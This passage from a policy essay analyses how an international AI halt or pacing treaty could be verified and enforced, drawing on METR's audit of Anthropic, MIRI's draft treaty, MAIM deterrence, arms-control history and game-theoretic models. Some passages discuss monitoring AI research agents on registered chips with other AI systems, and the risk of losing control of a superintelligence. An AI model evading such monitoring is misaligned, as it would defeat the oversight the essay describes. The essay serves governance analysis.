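METR soon published two results. The first was an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that on well-specified tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Because of that uncertainty, if a pacing agreement had limited progress to twice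 the old rate, evaluators with eleven weeks of good access could not have said whether Anthropic was complying.

The second result shows the value of an outside opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

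METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning themselves. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

Funding is another weakness. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for the assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for similar work and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

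The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that evaluators can verify much yet, because companies do not make precise, standardised claims about safety and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A research ban could give auditors something more definite to check, such as whether a team had tested a new training method, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as new.

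### Between rival states

*Article IX* would place international auditors in former AI laboratories and in organisations whose lawful work resembles forbidden research. Their daily work might look much like METR's, but the companies would have far less reason to cooperate. Anthropic invited METR in and can stop it from publishing secrets. A treaty would require Anthropic to admit auditors whose reports went to a council that included China, and Chinese companies to admit auditors whose reports went to the United States. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which it could hardly protect if one of the auditors worked for a rival's government.

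This conflict would be less severe under a halt than under pacing, because companies would no longer be developing new frontier methods and auditors would have fewer new secrets to learn. Under a pacing agreement, auditors would see the industry's newest and most valuable methods. Even under a halt, though, existing secrets would help a state that planned to leave the treaty and race ahead. If governments refused resident auditors, they could require companies to keep records and show them to inspectors on request. Scher thinks states would accept this more readily, but it would give weaker evidence.

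Auditors also see only the organisation they work in. A government could move a few researchers to a secret site while their old company continued to comply. Embedded auditors would not find that site by themselves, but they could make it difficult for the state to use its best-equipped laboratories for banned research, and they might hear from colleagues when people disappeared.

Good access would not always settle a dispute, either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. They could publish their conclusions and accept the uncertainty, but American and Chinese officials looking at equally ambiguous evidence might each decide that the other side was cheating.

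### When AI systems do the research

For now, most AI research needs both experts and chips. Scher points out that once AI systems can do this research by themselves, a secret project will need only chips. A handful of people could then direct work that once took hundreds, so informants, interviews and staff tracking would become less useful. The change is already under way. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

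Automation would help inspectors in one way, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. On registered chips, inspectors could record everything an AI agent did and have other AI systems search the records for forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so this monitoring would give strong assurance only if inspectors had found nearly all the chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, since a state could use them both to run AI agents that do research and to test the agents' ideas.

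Governments could instead try to control the models, for example by allowing chips to run only those on an approved list, but testers cannot yet prove that a model is unable to do AI research. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. Governments could also try to keep capable models from spreading, although Scher doubts that any company's security would stop a determined and well-funded state. A state that steals such a model before the treaty begins could run it on hidden chips afterwards, and may need very few people who could reveal the project.

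## What happens when a state breaks the rules or stays out

Suppose American intelligence officers suspect that a warehouse in western China holds several thousand unregistered AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would first ask China to explain and would inform the treaty's Executive Council of the request. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened its ten-day deadline for an answer because AI changes so quickly.

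### From suspicion to a response

If the answer did not satisfy the United States, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Even if the council agreed at once, about six days could pass between the first question and the visit, which is plenty of time to delete files but very little to empty a warehouse unnoticed.

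The council might well not agree to an inspection, because it would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of its own warehouse. The earlier draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block, because they go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop them.

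Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries outvote it on inspections. They could instead allow each other a fixed number of inspections that neither may refuse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, at first allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year. Those inspections covered only listed sites, however, and an AI treaty would have to cover unlisted ones too.

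After an inspection, the council would decide whether China had broken the treaty. It could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. It would again need consensus, so it could rule against Brazil or France but not against either of the two countries that matter most.

MIRI's draft therefore lets governments act without a ruling. Any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and governments must try other measures first except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons, targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and must not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to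 retaliate.

| Response | Who decides under MIRI's draft | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China can veto measures against itself |
| Trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans | Each government; the council can also call for sanctions | Slow, and costly for countries that trade heavily with the violator |
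| Action by the UN Security Council | The Security Council | Any of its five permanent members can veto it |
| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Any party with credible evidence | The target may retaliate, or may have copied the model elsewhere |

The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but an attacker that sits on the council could veto a finding against itself. The threshold for using force may also be lower than it looks, because the draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt at superintelligence. A government could cite a single such run as grounds for an attack.

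The legal basis for a strike is doubtful too. MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack, and training a model is very different from the usual examples, such as an army massing at a border. Parties to the treaty could agree in advance not to treat a strike as aggression. A strike on a country that had never joined would probably still be illegal without the Security Council's approval, because that country would not have consented and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

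### Enforcement inside a state

If a company trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge, the police and courts can deal with it. Under MIRI's draft, a government that discovers such a run must stop it and report it to the treaty's technical body. To do this, it would need laws that require permits for large clusters and training runs and punish anyone who operates without one. Congress has passed similar laws for earlier treaties. A 1998 act bound American firms to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amendments to the Clean Air Act carried out the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

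The penalties would have to be severe, because a company that expected to control the world's most valuable technology might treat even a very large fine as a cost of doing business. Prison sentences for executives and the loss of the company's chips would probably deter it more. Scher and colleagues note that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 already allowed prison sentences for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest rewards. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Governments could similarly fund safety research jobs for people whose work a halt made illegal.

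Informants need protection from both their employers and their governments. The draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would treat retaliation against an informant or the informant's family as a violation in itself. These rules would work well against a company in a country with independent courts, but they would do little for a scientist who exposed a government's secret project, because that government would control the police. The scientist would have to leave the country, so the draft adds travel documents and safe passage to the offer of asylum. A 1992 American law set a precedent by offering up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

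### Countries that stay out

A state that never joins the treaty would not violate it by training a frontier model, but MIRI's draft is meant to deny such a state the means to do so. Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any non-party. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell non-parties other advanced chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That category includes the processors in phones and laptops and many of the chips in cars, so a country that stayed out could face electronics shortages across its economy. The shortages would put great pressure on its government, but most of the people they hurt would have nothing to do with AI.

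Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although Scher and colleagues would consider ending this too. The AI chips that non-parties already own would become obsolete within a few years. Even members would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chip-making machines, because a country might join, build up its factories and then leave. In return, MIRI suggests offering members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure.

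The Montreal Protocol shows how well this combination can work. Governments signed it in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it took effect in 1989. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from 1991, money from a special fund. By 2009 every UN member state had joined, and countries have phased out more than 98% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

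Trade limits should work even better on AI chips, because fewer companies make them. But manufacturers soon found substitutes for most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and a state that gave up frontier AI would have no substitute for it. Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air, while a secret training run releases nothing that a distant laboratory could measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

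An embargo also works only on countries that depend on others for chips, so it would be very effective against most of the world but much less so against China, which is building its own supply chain. If a non-party started a dangerous project anyway, MIRI's proposal would allow the same Protective Actions as against a member.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

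The argument is that a government would fear a rival coming close to superintelligence, because the rival might use it to develop weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. No assurance of peaceful intentions would remove that fear. But frontier AI projects are easy to attack, because they need huge data centres that are hard to hide, their security is weak, and their chips come from a fragile supply chain. A threatened government could therefore sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and then with missiles if necessary. If every government expects this, none has much to gain by trying to dominate the others.

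Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence because the threatened state acts before the danger arrives instead of retaliating afterward. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a country can wait safely if it could survive a nuclear attack and strike back, but that waiting is far more dangerous here because the country might have no means of striking back if a rival built a controlled superintelligence first.

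Critics object that nobody knows which step should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest the trigger should be a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach it in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. Events since then support MIRI. AI agents already do much of the research work at OpenAI while people set the direction, and there is no obvious point at which that becomes full automation.

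Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said how bad a cyberattack would have to be for it to respond with nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. The power grid comparison is not very reassuring, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually inside private companies.

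Governments may also misjudge how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or miss a better training method and fail to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model developed cheaply. If each side fears that the other will strike early, each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but say that it comes from the race itself. In their view, open discussion of limits and a graded series of responses would make a mistaken attack less likely.

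Sabotage might only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers can reload a saved copy of a model and continue. In the war games that the post's author attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it.

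A state that gives in to a rival's threat to destroy its AI project loses the project anyway, so the threat might not deter anyone, according to RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend heavily on protection. If that state ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions.

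The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies secured their projects well enough to stop covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression and that stopping it is self-defence. That may be a fair moral argument, but a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would be unlikely to accept it.

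Mutual sabotage therefore looks like a poor substitute for a treaty, though it could support one. MIRI would set the limits much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, and argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. So both sides want limits that governments can check and back with the threat of force.

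Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that leads to an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at ways the United States could reassure its rivals, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks without trying to win the race or slow it. These measures could make a panicked attack less likely, but they would not reduce the danger that a developer loses control of its own system.

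### What happened under earlier treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties, and its inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. Enforcement had different results in three countries that did join.

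Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors with far greater powers then dismantled it. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. In 2003 the two countries invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. Inspectors had found no evidence that it had restarted its nuclear programme, and the invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

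North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, after international inspectors concluded that it had hidden some of its plutonium production. A deal in 1994 froze its main reactor but collapsed in 2002. The country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002. Sanctions followed in 2006 and the Stuxnet cyberattack in 2010, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018 while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could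 no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium.

An AI treaty could copy the routine inspections and the tracking of scarce materials, with chips in place of uranium. Iraq's case also shows that inspectors need access to undeclared sites, and that a government can go to war over a violation that is not happening. North Korea took 13 years to get from the refused inspection to its first test, and Iran's dispute had lasted 23 years when the bombing began, but an AI project might need only months. Bombing would also achieve less than it does against centrifuges, because a developer can copy a finished model to another country in advance.

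The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then expanded its secret weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

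The Soviet biological weapons program is probably the closest precedent for violating a ban on AI research. Soviet laboratories hid weapons work behind legitimate biology, and an AI laboratory could similarly hide banned research behind permitted projects. An insider exposed what satellites had not, which supports protecting informants. A ban on AI would be easier to verify in one respect, because frontier development requires thousands of chips from a few factories, while a biological weapons laboratory does not. That advantage would shrink as improved training methods reduced the number of chips needed.

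The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has done much better. Members declared 97 production facilities, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under inspection. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept using chemical weapons. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in 2018, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

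Supervised destruction would work well for chips too, and Syria shows that a threat can persuade a government to sign. But the major powers had little military use for chemical weapons by the 1990s, so they lost little by giving them up, whereas they expect a great deal from AI. Anything a state hid would also matter more. The chemical weapons Syria kept killed people in several towns, while MIRI fears that one hidden AI project could kill everyone.

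### Enforcing the rules against a nuclear power

Governments have threatened or bombed Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which had nuclear weapons, but no one has used force to make a nuclear-armed major power obey an arms treaty. The Western governments that later bombed Syria took no comparable action against the Soviet Union over its much larger biological weapons programme.

American officials faced this problem at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when a UN commission endorsed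 the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The dispute over who should give up what, and when, could easily return. China might want the United States to stop its most advanced projects before admitting inspectors, while the United States might want inspections first. This should be easier to settle now, because both countries have frontier AI companies and could stop on the same day. The dispute over the veto is no easier to settle. Punishing the Soviet Union could have meant a major war even if it had accepted Baruch's rule, and punishing China or the United States could mean one today.

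When a nuclear power breaks a treaty, the other side usually leaves it. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty and withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either. Under an AI halt, each side could threaten to resume development if the other cheated. The threat would be believable and might deter cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

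MIRI's rules on leaving are much stricter than those of the INF Treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large AI clusters and chip-making machines or hand them over. It could still be attacked after leaving if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms might be enforceable against a small country, but a nuclear power that had decided to leave would probably keep its chips and dare the others to take them by force.

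Scher and colleagues therefore mention ways to disable a violator's chips without bombing data centres. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres to shut the chips down permanently. They could also make chips that run only while several governments keep renewing a licence, or move important clusters to third countries that could seize them. Licences seem the safest option, because a government could let one lapse for a week during a dispute and then restore it. A permanent switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and in a crisis one side might use it to cripple hospitals and banks that depended on AI. Either system would need much more secure chips than those in use now, and neither would affect chips that inspectors had not found. China would also have to let foreign governments control the chips it makes for itself.

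## How long an agreement could hold, and what should end it

If the main answer to cheating by a nuclear power is to resume the race, an agreement lasts only while both powers prefer halting to racing. A simple game shows when they would. Two states each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 5. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 100. Barring disaster, a state that races alone gets 10 and the one that halted gets −2, while two racers get 3 each. The numbers are illustrative. Averaging over the two outcomes gives a state the following payoffs:

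| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5 | −2 − 98*p* |
| Race | 10 − 110*p* | 3 − 103*p* |

When a rival halts, racing is better than halting only if 10 − 110*p* is more than 5, or *p* is below about 4.5%. Racing is always the best response to a racing rival, because halting alone gives up the prize without removing the danger.

Below 4.5% the problem is temptation. Both states would be better off halting together, but each would cheat if it could, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. Above 4.5% the problem is trust. Neither state wants to cheat on a rival that has halted, but each will race if it expects the other to. Halting is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is also halting exceeds

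(1 − *p*) / (21*p*).

If the risk of disaster is 5%, a state needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will comply. At 10% it needs to be 43% sure, and at 20% only 19%. The risk below which a state would be tempted to cheat, even if it trusted its rival, also depends on how bad leaders think a disaster would be. If they rated the harm at 20 instead of 100, that threshold would be about 17%.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the problem is trust, so verification could be far from perfect and still work. States would race only if they expected superintelligence to give them a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of and the most likely to provoke an attack while it was being built. *Against racing to AGI* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. The argument holds only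 for governments that believe the danger is large, and many officials may think it is smaller than that.

Governments may race to build superintelligence even if they see the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it builds superintelligence.

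### What rivals know about each other

The simple game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created more than about 14.4%, a state would do better to halt even while its rival raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar result in a model where each racer accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, the outcome depends on how much the states trust each other.

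This is partly because a state that pauses in this model can still win, which would be unlikely under a real halt. Roussel and colleagues also argue that concern about losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and government summits. These are evidence that more people are worried, but not that any government now values safety enough to cross either boundary.

An older model suggests that information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, leave out the option of halting and ask how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from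 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*en*)

when *μ* is less than *en*, and zero otherwise. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams and half the enmity it is zero. But if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

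The teams in that model choose only once and cannot respond to each other, so its result does not necessarily count against inspections. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other does. If each immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because neither can expect the other to follow in time. Inspectors therefore help most by showing that a rival has stopped, and could do harm by revealing how close behind it is. Quick detection can also backfire, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop may prefer to wait and stop second.

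A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Only racing is stable when the risk of catastrophe is low, and only pacing when it is high. At intermediate risk either can last, so two firms with the same interests could end up racing or pacing depending on what each expects. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, also finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could make cooperation possible.

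People may not calculate like this under pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but also added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers conclude that fear of falling behind, early habits, the opponent's choices and attitudes to risk encouraged unsafe development. However, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one player's mistake would ruin both.

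### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how the time available to answer a secret breakout changes during a halt. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* has a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published work, products and leaked secrets. Its speed is

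own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability),

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. In the end only the follower's own, slower research closes the gap. If that research adds *a* units of capability a month and the gap at the start is *G*, catching up takes

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

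Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with 80% of its progress coming from diffusion. If the unit is one month of its progress, *G* is 6, *a* is 0.2 and *δ* is about 0.13. The follower then needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Gan inferred the 80% from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measuring it, by working out how much diffusion would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in about six months.

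### When monitoring can hold an agreement together

In Gan's agreement, both countries stop improving their models and continue safety research. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Either country would therefore cheat if nobody were monitoring it, so Gan is studying the problem of temptation, which is the harder of the two.

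Monitoring catches a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The other country has a response window of *w* months, after which restarting its own programme would be too late. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A cheat who is caught gets 1.0, because both countries then race, and one who is not gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

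Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets that cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9, months.

At the start of the halt, the window for catching a breakout is 12 months, and 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter a government that weighs average gains and losses. But that rate gives only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, so a government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. With the most monitoring either country would accept, the chance of catching it is still only about 49%. Cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. A government that feared extinction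 would probably accept more monitoring than Gan assumes, but it would also want a much better chance of catching a breakout.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan assumes that the world's stock of chips doubles every six months, even during a halt, and that research speed rises with the square root of that stock. A country that starts cheating a year into the halt therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. After that year, the visible gap between the two countries has not changed, but the time the follower needs to catch up has fallen from 12 months to 8.6. After two years, it is 5.7 months.

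The leader must detect the breakout and restart its own programme within that time. If detection took ten months and restarting were immediate, the leader would respond in time to a breakout on the agreement's first day but not to one a year later. Inspectors would therefore have to detect breakouts faster as the agreement aged.

The window falls below the required 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for the monitoring it needs. This result assumes a planned halt of 36 months, no delay in restarting and the payoffs above. It also fixes at 12 months the time the follower has to answer a breakout by the leader. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

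| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
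| The leader's own breakout also speeds up as chips accumulate, and 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind | Cannot start |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost to its planned end, because after month 31.8 the halt would end before a cheater could catch up. The last row is the most worrying for a treaty between near equals, because a follower with equal chips needs only 4.4 months to catch up. But halving the cost of monitoring would let even that agreement begin.

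The 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast, because Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The model also treats catching up with the frozen leader as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader during the halt, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first. If only finishing first mattered, that breakout would fail. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, since more chips make a secret programme faster under almost any assumptions.

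The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, but the AI Futures Project scenario behind the rest of the model has an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In that scenario, the leading country would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat doesn't deter its rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that believe racing is very dangerous are more willing to halt, but they can also be less willing to punish a rival that does not.

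### Chips that accumulate during a halt

The same growth in chips creates a danger after a halt ends lawfully, because development would resume at a faster pace. At Gan's rate, the world would have 16 times as many chips after two years and 64 times as many after three. Development that would have taken 18 months without a halt would take about 11 months after a one-year halt, six and a half after two years, less than four after three and about one after five. Safety researchers would have had more time during the halt, but they would have much less time to examine each new model before the next one arrived.

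Chips would probably not accumulate that fast. Gan treats their growth as fixed, but companies barred from training larger models would have less reason to buy them. Companies would still want chips to run existing models for customers, though, and could switch those chips to training when the halt ended. If they expected the halt to end on a known date, they might even buy chips in advance.

In Gan's model, the extra safety research outweighs this faster restart, and a 36-month halt by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%. But Gan assumes that safety lessons from today's systems keep their full value for much stronger ones, and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, a 24-month halt leaves a 79% risk of catastrophe instead of 7%.

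Governments could reduce the jump by controlling how fast companies resume development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, compares two ways a developer could restart after a 12-month pause. If the developer returns to its old pace and uses the extra chips to serve customers, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If it instead puts the usual share of its larger stock of chips into research, the chance is 20%, although the pause in that case also begins six weeks later. Inspectors would have to keep working after the halt to enforce the slower restart.

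A limit on chip production would address the cause of both problems. If the number of chips stayed constant, the follower's catch-up time would stay at somewhat more than 12 months throughout the halt, and companies could not build up a stockpile to use when the halt ended. If governments allowed fewer new chips than wore out, the time to respond would grow. Slowing growth without stopping it would help less. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, lengthens it to 14.9.

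A limit on chip production would burden everyone who uses AI, because the same chips run the models that stay legal. It also could not create a response window between countries that started nearly equal. And if methods kept improving threefold a year, the effective capacity of a fixed stock of chips would still double every seven and a half months.

### Conditions for ending the limits

Most proposals cover starting a halt in much more detail than ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks for guidance in earlier treaties: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, two treaties on nuclear proliferation and prohibition, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the treaties protecting the ozone layer. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had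 achieved its purpose. They mainly set time limits or set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke grades seven possible conditions for relaxing a training limit. The accuracy grade reflects how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and the verifiability grade reflects how easily the parties could agree that the condition had been met. The table also shows how much freedom each condition leaves to states and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

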